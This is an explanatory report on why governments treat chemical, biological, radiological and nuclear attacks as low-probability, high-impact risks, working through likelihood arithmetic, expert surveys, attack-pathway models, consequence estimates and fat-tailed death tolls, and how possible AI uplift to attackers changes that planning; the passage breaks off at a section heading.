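# Why weapons of mass destruction are treated as a low-probability, high-impact risk, and how that shapes government planning for AI

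## What "low probability, high impact" means in weapons planning

Weapons of mass destruction can kill very large numbers of people indiscriminately. The term traditionally covers nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Governments now usually add radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, and call the group CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Outside war, attacks with these weapons have very rarely killed more than a handful of people, yet governments pay every year for vaccine stockpiles, radiation detectors and specialist emergency teams. The usual justification is that a large CBRN attack is a "low-probability, high-impact" event, meaning that it probably won't happen this year but would do so much harm that it deserves preparation anyway. The same reasoning now appears in debates about artificial intelligence, because some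 AI systems might help people make such weapons.

The phrase leaves a good deal open, starting with which weapon the speaker has in mind.

### Four kinds of weapon under one name

Treating nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as a separate category is partly a convention. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993), a study for the US Congress, notes that Allied fire-bombing killed up to 100,000 people in Tokyo during the Second World War without any of these weapons. But it also gives reasons for the separate category. A single aircraft or missile carrying one of these weapons can kill as many people as thousands of planeloads of conventional arms, and most countries have renounced such weapons by treaty.

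Weapons of mass destruction differ greatly in their effects. A nuclear weapon can be more than a million times as powerful as the same weight of ordinary explosive, and it adds radiation and fallout to blast and heat. Chemical weapons are poisons. Biological weapons use disease-causing organisms, which can be many times deadlier than chemical agents of the same weight, and some of the diseases spread from person to person, so they can kill people who were not exposed in the attack. A radiological weapon contaminates land and poisons people but leaves buildings standing. The Office of Technology Assessment considered its effects much closer to those of a chemical weapon than to those of a nuclear one.

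The weapons differ just as much in how hard they are to obtain. A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, which few states produce and which they guard closely, whereas many toxic chemicals are ordinary industrial goods. Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, describes a University of Maryland database of plots and attacks by groups and individuals acting independently of any state. Of its 593 events, 76.9% involve a chemical agent and 3% involve an attempt to get nuclear material. The harder weapons could generally do more harm. The UK Cabinet Office's *Smaller scale CBRN attacks*, an entry in the national risk register, describes a radiological release as relatively localised, but a nuclear or widespread biological attack as catastrophic. A single probability for "a CBRN attack" is therefore of little use to a planner, because the easier weapons account for most of the likelihood and the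 harder ones for most of the possible deaths.

### Likelihood needs a size and a period

The US Department of Homeland Security's lexicon of risk terms defines likelihood as the "chance of something happening" (DHS, 2010). Planners need a more precise definition, such as the chance that an event of a stated size happens at least once in a stated period, because "low probability" has no clear meaning unless both the size and the period are given.

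The probability of an attack depends on the size of attack being considered. Binder's database records 284 attacks or attempted attacks worldwide between 1990 and 2024, an average of about eight a year, though there have been fewer lately. For much of that time, the chance of at least one somewhere in a given year was close to 100%. Most were small, and only 65 are known to have killed anyone through the agent itself. There is no recorded case of a non-state attack killing a million people. The probability also depends on location. The UK Cabinet Office notes that British emergency services regularly handle small hazardous incidents, but that the country has never had a large deliberate CBRN attack.

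The period matters because small yearly chances accumulate. Suppose the chance of the event in any one year is p, that p stays the same, and that what happens in one year has no bearing on the next. The chance of getting through one year without the event is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through T years is that number multiplied by itself T times. So:

chance of at least one event in T years = 1 − (1 − p)^T

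| Yearly chance | Over 10 years | Over 30 years | Over 100 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 26.0% | 63.4% |
| 10% | 65.1% | 95.8% | over 99.9% |

A politician might reasonably ignore a yearly chance of 0.1%, which comes to 0.4% over a four-year term. The same yearly chance comes to 7.7%, or about one in thirteen, over an 80-year life.

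A chance over several years can also be converted to a yearly chance. If P is the chance over T years, the yearly chance is 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T), so a forecast of 5% over twenty years means about 0.26% a year. Simple division gives nearly the same answer (0.25%) when the chances are small, but it fails when they are large. A 65% chance over ten years is 10% a year, while division gives 6.5%.

A quoted probability of a successful attack can mislead readers if it assumes that someone attempts one. DHS splits the likelihood of a successful attack into the chance that someone attempts it and the chance that the attempt succeeds. In its worked example, guards fail to stop an attacker 10% of the time and security equipment independently fails 30% of the time, so an attempt succeeds 0.1 × 0.3 = 3% of the time. If the chance of an attempt in a given year were 10%, the yearly likelihood of a successful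 attack would be 0.3%.

### Expected loss

Consequence is the harm if the event happens. DHS counts human, economic and psychological harm, along with damage to an organisation's ability to do its job. Deaths are the easiest of these to compare across threats. Multiply the yearly chance p by the consequence C and the result is the expected loss:

expected loss = p × C

This is an average over many imagined repetitions of the same year. It is not a forecast for any particular one.

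A threat that kills 20 people every year can look worse than one that has a 0.1% chance each year of killing one million people and otherwise kills nobody. The second threat's expected toll is 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 deaths a year, fifty times that of the first. But after thirty years, the first will have killed 600 people, and there is a 97% chance that the second will have killed none. Anyone who set budgets by past deaths would then spend more on the first threat, even though the second is larger if expected deaths are the right measure.

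The real record looks a lot like the steady threat. Binder counts 546 known deaths from CBRN agents in attacks by non-state groups and individuals over 35 years, about 16 a year worldwide, and says the true figure is probably higher. Even after a generous correction, the toll would be far below those of many ordinary hazards. If casualties are the measure, heavy spending against such attackers has to be justified mostly by attacks that have not happened.

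A real assessment has to cover many possible attacks, so it adds them up. The National Academies' *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, a review of the department's method, writes the total for a set of biological agents as

R = Σ pᵢE(Cᵢ)

For each agent i, pᵢ is the probability that an attacker uses it and E(Cᵢ) is the average consequence if so. Each agent's share of R is its relative risk. DHS gives a hypothetical case of three agents with expected deaths of 10,000, 7,000 and 3,000, whose shares are 50%, 35% and 15%. It suggests that relative figures may serve decision makers better than absolute ones because the inputs are so uncertain. Relative figures help rank the agents, but they don't help decide whether the whole group deserves more money than floods do, which depends on the absolute figures.

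National security agencies often write the same idea as risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence, where threat and vulnerability together take the place of p. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) uses this version but warns against reading it as a literal equation, because the factors change as attackers adapt to defences. DHS similarly notes that where human choice is involved, the probability of an event may depend on its consequences. A terrorist, unlike an earthquake, might choose the city where the damage would be greatest. The product p × C is still usable, but p has to be the probability of a particular attack given what the attacker wants and what the defender has already done.

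### Unlikely, poorly known, changing

Discussions of CBRN attacks often conflate the claims that a mass-casualty attack is unlikely, that nobody knows its probability well, and that its probability is changing. None of these implies the others. A lottery ticket's chance of winning, for example, is tiny but known exactly, and it stays the same every week.

Not knowing the probability of a rare threat is not by itself a reason to rank it lower. In the example above, suppose the yearly chance of the million-death attack could be anything from 0.01% to 1%. The expected loss is then between 100 and 10,000 deaths a year, so even the lowest estimate exceeds the other threat's 20. The two threats tie only if the yearly chance is 0.002%, or one in 50,000. If the range extends down to one in a million, however, the expected loss at that end is one death a year, and either threat could rank higher.

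Waiting for data is of limited help in estimating the probability of an attack. Thirty years without one have a 97% chance of occurring if the yearly probability is 0.1%, and a 99.7% chance if it is 0.01%, so an attack-free record of that length provides little evidence about which figure is closer to the truth.

A yearly risk can rise several-fold and still count as "low probability" in ordinary speech. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, models what would happen if AI systems gave more science graduates certain dangerous skills. On its assumptions, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. That would raise the chance of at least one such epidemic over thirty years from 4.4% to 26%.

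When p changes over time, the formula for T years needs a separate factor for each year. Five years at 0.1% followed by five at 1% give a ten-year chance of 5.4%, compared with 1.0% if p had stayed at 0.1%. More research can narrow the uncertainty about p, but it doesn't stop p from changing in the meantime. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this problem the "evidence dilemma", a term the Federation of American Scientists has adopted. AI capabilities change faster than anyone can collect evidence about their effects, so governments may choose the wrong measures if they act early, or face risks they can no longer easily reverse if they wait.

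### Where AI enters

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) separates two kinds of AI system by how they might contribute to biological harm. Large language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots, might give people information and help them plan. According to the Federation of American Scientists, by May 2026 the leading general-purpose systems could search and summarise large bodies of text, write software, analyse scientific material and help users plan tasks with many steps, though unevenly. An agent is a large language model that can use software and carry out steps on its own. Biological design tools are narrower systems that developers train on biological data to predict or design things such as proteins. The worry is that someone might use one to design something harmful that does not exist in nature.

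The distinction may not last. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, says he expects researchers to put their questions to general agents, which will call up specialised tools and explain the results in plain language. Users might then no longer need the expertise to run those tools themselves. In *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs*, Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini (2026) expect AI to enable more sophisticated weapons but also to improve the detection of attacks and the response to them.

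Specialists use "uplift" to mean how much AI improves an attacker's chance of success compared with the other tools available. A chatbot that repeats what a library book already explains gives no uplift, even if its answer looks alarming. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's safety policy, which refers to material uplift "beyond other publicly available research or tools" and proposes to measure it by comparing a group that has the model with a group that doesn't.

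*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word presupposes an improvement that the evidence does not always show. The word also leaves open which task AI helps with. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) distinguishes help with describing a biological threat from help with carrying out the laboratory work, which it calls "real uplift risk", and stresses that the gap between the two is large for people without training. Uplift may also depend on the weapon, since *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports different results for different kinds of CBRN weapons.

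How much danger uplift adds depends on the baseline risk, which here is the likelihood of an attack without the AI capability in question but with existing protections, such as police and export controls, in place. DHS likewise defines baseline risk as the current level of risk with existing protective measures in place. Suppose AI doubles the yearly chance of an attack that would kill a million people. That adds 1,000 expected deaths a year if the baseline is one in 1,000, but ten if it is one in 100,000. Two people who agree on how much an AI system helps an attacker can therefore differ a hundredfold in their estimates of the added danger if they assume different baselines.

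The baseline can also shift. Once anyone can download a capable model for free, it arguably counts among the "publicly available tools". The next model may then show little uplift over it, even though the total risk has grown since before either existed. A planner who looks only at the uplift from each new model could miss the total increase.

These examples use numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. Actual estimates of p come from a limited historical record and expert opinion, and estimates of C for attacks that have never happened rely heavily on models. Planners have to use these estimates to decide when a small and uncertain chance of enormous harm deserves priority over harms that occur every year.

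## How the likelihood of an attack is estimated

Analysts estimate the chance of a CBRN attack mainly by counting past attacks, asking experts, or breaking an attack into steps and multiplying the chances of completing each one. The estimates vary widely. Bunn (2006), in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, noted that informed observers had put the chance of a nuclear terrorist attack on a major city within ten years between 1% and 50%. For the same attack, a planner who used 50% would calculate an expected loss fifty times as large as a planner who used 1%.

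### Counting past attacks

Chemical agents account for 83.5% of the 284 attacks and attempted attacks in the database that Binder describes. Only 28 involved a biological agent, and the most recent radiological attack was in 2009. Every biological attack since 2011 has used a toxin, which is a poison made by a living organism. Toxins do not spread from person to person, so the recent record contains nothing like a deliberately started epidemic.

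The frequency of CBRN plots and attacks has varied a lot around its average for the database's 35 years. It rose quickly in the early 1990s and has generally fallen since about 2000. Binder links the main surges in attacks to the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007, and its successor, the Islamic State, from 2014 to 2017. Since 2021 all the recorded attacks have taken place in Ukraine and Russia.

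The National Academies' *Chemical Terrorism* (2024) counts roughly 200 terrorist uses of chemical agents between 1990 and 2020, 100 of them by five groups. These events are far from independent, since a group that has learned to make an agent may use it a dozen times. The chance of an attack next year depends heavily on whether another such group is active, which a simple average of attacks per year doesn't account for.

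The count also depends on what governments disclose. In 1998 the Chinese government reported 22 events by a single group, and it reported only two others in the whole period. The count depends too on who is considered an attacker, and the main database leaves out most purely criminal poisonings. Binder's team has begun a separate list of criminal cases. The 71 events on it, mostly from 2014 to 2023, caused at least 64 deaths and 3,180 injuries.

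One of the two attacks that come up in almost every discussion of the subject is Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 release of sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway. According to Transformer, the attack killed 14 people and severely injured 50 others, but could have killed hundreds, potentially thousands, if the cult had carried out its original plan. One can read this as evidence that even an organised and determined group struggles to cause mass deaths, or that the world narrowly avoided a much worse attack, but a database of deaths records 14 in either case.

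In the other case, letters containing anthrax, a disease-causing bacterium, killed five people in the United States in 2001. Olvera, in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, calls this the only fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s. If there has been only one in about 35 years, the yearly rate is very uncertain, and a standard 95% confidence interval for it runs from less than 0.1% to about 16%.

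### What a clean record can rule out

For the largest attacks, the count is zero. Zero events still put a limit on the rate. Suppose attacks occur independently at a constant average rate of λ a year. The chance of seeing none in n years is then e^(−λn). Statisticians commonly reject a rate if it would make the observed record less than 5% likely, and e^(−λn) equals 0.05 when λn is 2.996. So:

upper limit on the yearly rate ≈ 3/n

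Fifty years without an attack are therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a yearly rate of up to about 6%. If the rate were higher, the chance of fifty years without an attack would be less than one in twenty. This makes 6% an upper limit, and not necessarily a good estimate of the rate.

No non-state attacker killed a million people with a CBRN weapon in the 35 years that the database covers, so the upper limit on the annual probability of such an attack is 3/35, or about 8.6%. Multiplying this by a million deaths gives an expected toll of up to 86,000 a year, compared with the roughly 16 a year that the database records. The absence of such attacks is therefore consistent with both a negligible danger and one that exceeds most other hazards.

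The absence of a nuclear terrorist attack so far counts against some of the more alarming claims. An article from the US National Defense University's publisher, NDU Press (2018), describes how the investor Warren Buffett concluded that nuclear terrorism was virtually inevitable and barred his companies from insuring against it. The article illustrates his reasoning with a 10% yearly chance of an attack, which makes one almost certain within 50 years. At that rate, however, the chance of no attack from 1990 to the end of 2024 would have been only 2.5%.

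The limit also depends on which years are counted in n. Counting from 1945 gives about 80 years without a terrorist nuclear explosion and a limit of 3.8%. But Bunn argues that there may have been no group both willing and able to attempt one until the late 1980s. If so, the earlier years are not evidence of how often such groups succeed, and excluding them more than doubles the limit.

### Asking experts

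When the record is this thin, governments often turn to expert elicitation, a structured way of asking specialists for probabilities and combining their answers. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (2005) is a widely cited and fairly informal example. Richard Lugar, then chair of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, sent questionnaires to 132 specialists in national security and weapons proliferation, and 85 replied. He left out serving administration officials, tried to recruit from both the left and the right, and included several dozen people from other countries. Respondents knew he would publish their names but not link them to their answers.

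For nuclear weapons, Lugar asked about an attack involving a nuclear explosion anywhere in the world. For chemical and biological weapons, he asked about a major terrorist attack with "numerous fatalities", and for radiological weapons, a terrorist attack affecting a major portion of a city.

| Type of attack | Median, 5 years | Average, 5 years | Median, 10 years | Average, 10 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
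| Nuclear | 10% | 16.4% | 20% | 29.2% |
| Biological | 10% | 19.7% | 20% | 32.6% |
| Chemical | 15% | 20.1% | 15% | 30.5% |
| Radiological | 25% | 27.1% | 40% | 39.8% |

Most of the medians are roughly consistent with a steady yearly risk. A 10% chance over five years implies 19% over ten, close to the 20% that the survey found for nuclear and biological attacks. The chemical median is odd because it stays at 15% over both periods while the average rises by half.

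The experts' answers varied widely. One expert put the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years at zero, and four put it at 100%. For a chemical attack, three chose zero and three chose 100%. Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024), in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, estimated that the type of weapon and the length of the period together explained only 8% of the variation in the answers. The rest presumably reflects differences between the experts, but the survey didn't collect their reasoning. About 12% of all the answers fell between 50% and 59%, compared with about 4% in each of the neighbouring ranges, so many people probably wrote exactly 50%, and some of them may have meant that they had no idea.

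Lugar also suggested that the combined risk of some kind of WMD attack was as high as 50% over five years and 70% over ten. Booker and colleagues could not work out where these figures came from. Combining the medians as if the four risks were independent gives 48% and 67%, but Lugar warned that they were not independent.

Booker and colleagues report that none of the attacks had happened by 2024. The chemical question is harder to settle, because al-Qaeda in Iraq carried out a series of chemical attacks in 2007 and the survey did not define "numerous" deaths. Booker and colleagues conclude that the experts predicted poorly, but one decade without an attack is weak evidence for this. If the four ten-year averages had been correct and the risks independent, there would still have been a 20% chance of no attack of any kind. If the same odds had applied to a second decade, the chance of twenty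 years without an attack would have been 4%. The real figure would be somewhat higher because the risks share causes, but the averages do look too high.

Self-selection may have contributed. People who spend their careers on a threat may understand it best, but some of them probably chose the field because they already thought the threat was large. Of the 84 people who answered a question about their own country's spending on non-proliferation, 66 said it was too low and nobody said it was too high. Lugar said that the survey was not a scientific poll, but according to Booker and colleagues, most documents citing it have ignored this caution. They recommend that future surveys ask each expert for a range and an explanation as well as a single number.

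### Multiplying the steps

A pathway model makes the reasoning explicit. The analyst lists the steps that an attacker must complete and gives each one a probability, assuming that the attacker has completed the steps before it. If these probabilities are q1 to qk, a single attempt succeeds with probability q1 × q2 × … × qk. For N independent attempts:

P = 1 − (1 − q1 × q2 × … × qk)^N

If an attack requires five steps and each has a 50% chance of success, an attempt succeeds about 3% of the time. Across ten such attempts, the chance of at least one success is 27%.

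Bunn's model of nuclear terrorism is more detailed. In his numerical example, two capable groups worldwide each have a 30% chance of making a serious attempt to get a weapon or nuclear material in a given year, which gives an average of 0.6 attempts a year. Each attempt follows one of four routes.

| Route | Chance that a group chooses it | Chance that it succeeds | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
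| Theft by outsiders | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Theft by insiders | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Black-market purchase | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Supply by a state | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The products add up to 0.20, so a group obtains something usable in one attempt out of five. Bunn then assumes a 40% chance that the group can turn it into a working bomb and a 70% chance that the group delivers and detonates the bomb. The chance that an attempt succeeds is therefore 0.20 × 0.4 × 0.7, or 5.6%. At 0.6 attempts a year, the yearly chance of an attack is 1 − (1 − 0.056)^0.6, or 3.4%, and the ten-year chance is 29%.

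Bunn notes that this matches the average answer in Lugar's survey, but he calls the match a coincidence. His inputs are plausible guesses, and the result is sensitive to them. Halving both the chance of obtaining material and the chance of building a bomb would lower the ten-year figure to 8%. The number of attempts is also uncertain. Bunn knew of three to six in the previous fifteen years, which suggests a yearly chance of an attempt of 10% to 20% for each of two groups. He raised this to 30% to allow for undetected attempts. Using only the known attempts would lower the ten-year figure to between 11% and 21%.

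The political scientist John Mueller thinks estimates like these are far too high. In *The Atomic Terrorist* (2008), he describes a series of independent barriers, including obtaining highly enriched uranium, recruiting specialised scientists and keeping a long project secret, and calls the likelihood of success "vanishingly small". According to a University of Ottawa paper by Kwok, Mueller draws on Michael Levi, who identified 20 steps and argued that failure at any one would end the plot. If each step has a one-half chance of success, the plot has about a one in a million chance. At one third each, the chance is about one in 3.5 billion. With 0.6 attempts a year, even the higher of these chances implies one successful attack every 1.7 million years.

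Mueller also doubts that many groups are trying. A reply from Harvard's Belfer Center quotes his view that analysts have "substantially exaggerated" the nuclear intentions and capabilities of groups such as al-Qaeda. If he is right, N is smaller too. *Calming Our Nuclear Jitters*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, gives this scepticism some support by citing earlier warnings. J. Robert Oppenheimer warned in 1946 that three or four men could smuggle in the parts of a bomb and blow up New York, and the physicist Theodore Taylor called the problem "immediate" in the early 1970s.

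### Why the two estimates differ so much

Bunn and Mueller agree on some of the steps. Both think, for example, that a state is very unlikely to give a nuclear weapon to terrorists. Multiplication magnifies small differences, which helps explain the gap between their totals. A 20-step plot with an 87% chance of success at each step succeeds about as often as an attempt in Bunn's example. The difference between one in eighteen and one in a million could therefore result from whether a typical step is given an 87% or a 50% chance of success.

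The number of steps depends partly on how the analyst describes the attack. A purchase can be one step or four: finding a seller, raising the money, checking the goods and collecting them. If the analyst gives every step a probability of one half, the purchase comes out eight times less likely with four steps than with one. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) warns that an analyst can make a scenario very unlikely simply by adding details. Combining too many steps can also be a mistake. Bunn puts all the work of building a bomb into a single figure of 40%, which makes it easy to overlook how many separate things have to go right.

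Success at different steps can also be correlated. A group with enough money, discipline and technical skill to complete the first ten steps is probably better than average at the next ten. Suppose that 99 groups in 100 have a 50% chance at each of 20 steps, while the remaining one has a 90% chance at each. The average chance per step is 50.4%, and raising that to the 20th power gives about a one-in-a-million chance of completing all 20. But the capable group succeeds 12% of the time, so the true chance for a randomly chosen group is about one in 800. Using the average understates the risk by a factor of about a thousand because almost all of the risk comes from the one capable group in 100.

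Correlations between steps can also hurt the attacker. A suspicious purchase early in the plot may alert the police and make every later step harder. The formula can handle both cases if each step's probability is estimated given what has already happened.

Repeated attempts matter even more. If a group can try each of 20 steps twice, with a 50% chance of success each time, its chance of completing a step rises to 75% and its chance of completing the plot rises to about one in 315. With three tries at each step, the chance of completing the plot is about 7%, higher than Bunn's 5.6%. Mueller's argument therefore depends heavily on Levi's claim that any failure ends the plot. That claim seems right for a failure that leads to arrest, but if a scientist refuses to join, the group may only have to look for another.

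Attackers can also choose the easiest route. Bunn's example spreads the attempts across four routes, but a group that knew theft by insiders was the most promising route would always try that. Its chance of obtaining material would be 30% instead of 20%, and the ten-year chance of an attack would rise from 29% to 41%. For similar reasons, Bunn argues that the sites with the weakest security account for most of the risk of theft, and that the average level of security matters less.

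The one-in-a-million figure therefore looks too low, because it assumes that every group faces poor odds at every step and gets no second chance. Bunn's 29% may not be right either, as it depends on undetected attempts and on a guess about bomb-making that no data can check. The absence of an attack since 2006 doesn't disprove his figure, since at 3.4% a year there was an even chance that twenty years would pass without one.

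### Attackers who respond to defences

Engineers use the same kind of multiplication to estimate the risk of accidents in nuclear power stations. It works fairly well there because they can measure how often a valve fails, and strengthening a pump doesn't make the valve beside it fail more often. But a terrorist who learns that one target is better protected may choose another.

Suppose an attacker has two routes, with a 30% and a 20% chance of success, and takes the better one. The government then improves its defences and halves the first route's chance of success to 15%. The attacker switches to the second route and succeeds 20% of the time, but a model that treats the choice of route as fixed predicts 15%. The improvement lowers the attacker's chance of success by 10 percentage points, a third less than the 15 the model predicts. Further spending on the first route achieves nothing until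 the second becomes harder too.

The US government met this problem in its first bioterrorism risk assessment, which the Department of Homeland Security completed in January 2006, according to the National Academies. A committee of the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, reviewed the work at the department's request. In its 2008 report, the committee criticised mathematical and statistical mistakes that had corrupted the results, and models far more detailed than the data could support. It also raised more basic questions about how the assessment modelled terrorist behaviour. It wanted the department to treat terrorists as intelligent adversaries who observe defences and change their plans.

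A new vaccine lowers the average consequence of the disease it prevents, but it also makes that disease less attractive to an attacker, so the probability of an attack with it may fall while that of another disease rises. An analyst who estimates the vaccine's benefit by changing only the average consequence can therefore get the total risk across diseases wrong. Analysts have to derive the probabilities from a model of the attacker's choices. The Department of Homeland Security promised to adopt all the "credible, substantiated and actionable recommendations" in later assessments.

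The National Academies' 2024 report on nuclear risk says that reducing US vulnerabilities can change what adversaries do, so an analysis should make each probability depend on earlier decisions by both sides. It also found that US intelligence agencies do not analyse how adversaries interact with US plans and choices. Although these agencies study attackers' intentions most closely, they leave others to estimate how a new defence would change those intentions. The Department of Homeland Security has a model covering hundreds of CBRN agents, materials and devices and three categories of terrorist organisation, but the National Academies committee could not tell how the results guided strategy across the government.

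Adaptation can help the defender if attackers give up. Binder reports 32 CBRN plots that the plotters are known to have abandoned. At least 12 of these led to a plot with conventional weapons. In one case, in Sydney in 2017, plotters directed by the Islamic State abandoned a planned chemical attack, tried to put a bomb on an aircraft, then returned to a chemical plot, which the authorities stopped. In a count of CBRN attacks, the first change of plan would look like a success for the defender, although the same people were still trying to kill.

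### Why biological attacks are rare

The specialists Olvera interviewed, who have decades of laboratory experience, think biological weapons are rare partly because they are bad weapons. An attacker cannot control when or where a contagious disease spreads, and it may infect the attacker's own supporters. Vaccinating those supporters beforehand would be hard to hide. For nearly any practical goal, a bomb or a gun is cheaper, quicker and more predictable.

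Only a small proportion of terrorists try any new method, and fewer still choose an unconventional weapon, according to the National Academies' report on chemical terrorism. Most have little reason to experiment, and they may fear retaliation, the loss of public support or injury to themselves. The exceptions described in the report include groups that want mass casualties or unusual publicity, and the deadliest chemical attacks have often involved religious ideology or a cult with a charismatic leader.

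Skill is a further barrier, but specialists disagree about how many people have enough. Olvera asked two of them how many Americans could misuse the genetic information of viruses. Both multiplied a large population of trained people by the fraction with the necessary knowledge and equipment. One estimated 6,000 to 10,000 people in universities, and the other 40 to 70. They disagreed mainly about how difficult one laboratory stage is and whether colleagues would notice unauthorised work.

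Even the lower estimate is well above the number of known attackers, so motive must also matter. Transformer notes that the United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences each year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. Most people with the necessary skills have no wish to carry out such an attack, while would-be mass murderers usually lack those skills.

That explanation offers limited reassurance because the overlap between the two groups could grow. Transformer raises the possibility that AI could narrow the gap between skill and motive, and Olvera accepts that automated laboratories could reduce the competence an attacker needs. Easier production would change little if biological weapons are rare mainly because they are useless for most purposes, but it would matter much more if a few people already want to cause an epidemic and lack only the ability.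 Aum Shinrikyo, which pursued chemical and biological weapons, shows that such people have existed.

An analyst also cannot assume that newly capable people would be as peaceful as today's biologists. Years of training and supervision may screen out some dangerous people, and they give those who remain a career to lose. If a technology removed the need for that training, the number of capable people willing to attack could grow faster than the number of capable people overall.

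## How the possible death toll is estimated

Once planners have estimated the probability of an attack, they need to estimate how many people it might kill. Nobody has ever carried out the attacks that worry them most, so they start with a scenario and work out the toll through a chain of estimates, much as they do for the probability.

### From a scenario to a number

A scenario specifies a weapon, a place and the conditions on the day. The analyst then estimates how many people the weapon would reach, how many of them would fall ill, how many of the sick would die without treatment, and how many of those deaths the emergency response would prevent:

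deaths = people exposed × share who fall ill × share of the sick who die if untreated × (1 − share of those deaths that treatment prevents)

Suppose a hypothetical attack exposes 100,000 people and makes half of them ill, and 40% of the sick would die without treatment. With no response, the toll is 20,000. If treatment reaches 80% of the sick in time and saves 90% of those it reaches, it prevents 72% of the deaths and the toll falls to 5,600. If slow delivery means that treatment reaches only 20% of the sick in time, 16,400 people die, nearly three times as many.

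A single scenario is rarely enough to estimate the death toll, which depends on where and when the attack happens. For a nuclear terrorist attack, the US *Strategic National Risk Assessment* (2015) used a Department of Homeland Security model that simulated weapons of four sizes in nine American cities at twelve times of the year, to sample different weather. If the model ran every combination, it produced 432 results. The government keeps the death estimates secret, so outsiders can examine only the method.

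The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) uses a simpler procedure, which it describes in its *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2026). Its analysts list the forces that shape a risk, such as health technology and public behaviour. They assume that each force develops in a way that makes the outcome severe, but discard extreme or implausible versions. They then assess deaths and illness, the strain on hospitals and care services, and the disruption to the economy and society.

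Some models express the harm in money. *The economic impact of a bioterrorist attack* (Kaufmann, Meltzer and Schmid, 1997) modelled the release of three biological agents over a suburb of a major city. The estimated cost ranged from $477.7 million to $26.2 billion per 100,000 people exposed, a 55-fold difference due to the choice of agent alone. Starting preventive treatment quickly after the attack reduced the losses more than any other measure.

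### Local and contagious harm

Most CBRN weapons harm only people who come into contact with what the weapon releases. According to the *Strategic National Risk Assessment*, most radiological devices would affect an area ranging from less than a city block to several square miles. Most injuries from a dirty bomb, which scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosive, would probably come from the explosion itself. Chemical agents can act within minutes, which leaves emergency services little time to reduce the toll. A nuclear explosion reaches much further, but planners can still set an upper limit on deaths by counting the people within range of the blast, heat and fallout. They can do the same for biological agents that don't pass from person to person, such as anthrax.

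A contagious disease has no such boundary. Suppose an attack infects 100 people and each infected person infects two others. The next round of infections has 200 people, the one after that 400, and the fifth 3,200. Suppose also that a response cuts the number that each person infects to an average of one half. If the response is in place from the start, the outbreak dies out after about 200 infections in all. If it begins after the fifth round, the total is about 9,500. The total rises to 76,700 if it begins after the eighth round and 307,100 if it begins after the tenth.

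The upper limit on deaths from a biological attack depends on how easily the disease spreads and how soon people slow it down. An uncontrolled epidemic shrinks only when too few people are left to infect. An attack can go unnoticed for days or weeks, until people develop symptoms. When members of a religious community contaminated restaurant salad bars in Oregon in 1984, 751 people fell ill, and investigators took a year to establish that the contamination was deliberate.

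### The mathematics of fat tails

When growth compounds like this, a few outbreaks can account for most of the deaths. Statisticians call a distribution fat-tailed if rare, extreme events supply a large share of the total. The standard example is the power law, in which the probability density of an event of size x is proportional to x^(−α) above some minimum size. The exponent α determines how quickly large events become rare, and a smaller α means a fatter tail.

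Adding up the density for all events larger than m times the minimum, and dividing by the total, gives:

share of events larger than m times the minimum = m^(1−α)

To get their share of the deaths, weight each event by its size before adding. The extra factor of x raises the exponent by one:

share of all deaths from those events = m^(2−α)

Suppose the minimum is ten deaths and m is 1,000, so the large events are those that kill more than 10,000 people.

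| α | Events that kill more than 10,000 | Their share of all deaths | Average deaths per event |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 20 |
| 2.4 | 1 in 16,000 | 6% | 35 |
| 2.1 | 1 in 2,000 | 50% | 110 |

With α = 2.1, the deadliest 1 in 2,000 events cause half of all deaths. A historian with a record of 500 events would have a 78% chance of seeing none of these, and would then probably put the average toll far too low. Even if the historian added more ordinary events to the record, the error would go unnoticed until one of the rare events occurred.

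When α is 2 or below, the second formula doesn't work because the average grows without limit as larger events are included. The analyst then has to cap the death toll, for example at the number of people alive.

Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, points out that the toll of an epidemic can be fat-tailed even when its growth rate is not. If an epidemic grows at rate r for a time T before anyone controls it, its toll is proportional to e^(rT). If r varies between epidemics according to an exponential distribution with average r̄, very high growth rates are extremely rare, but the toll still follows a power law with α = 1 + 1/(r̄T). If T doubles for every epidemic, an α of 2.4 falls to 1.7, and the average toll is then limited only by the size of the population. A slow response therefore increases the toll of the worst epidemics much more than that of a typical one.

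### The terrorism record

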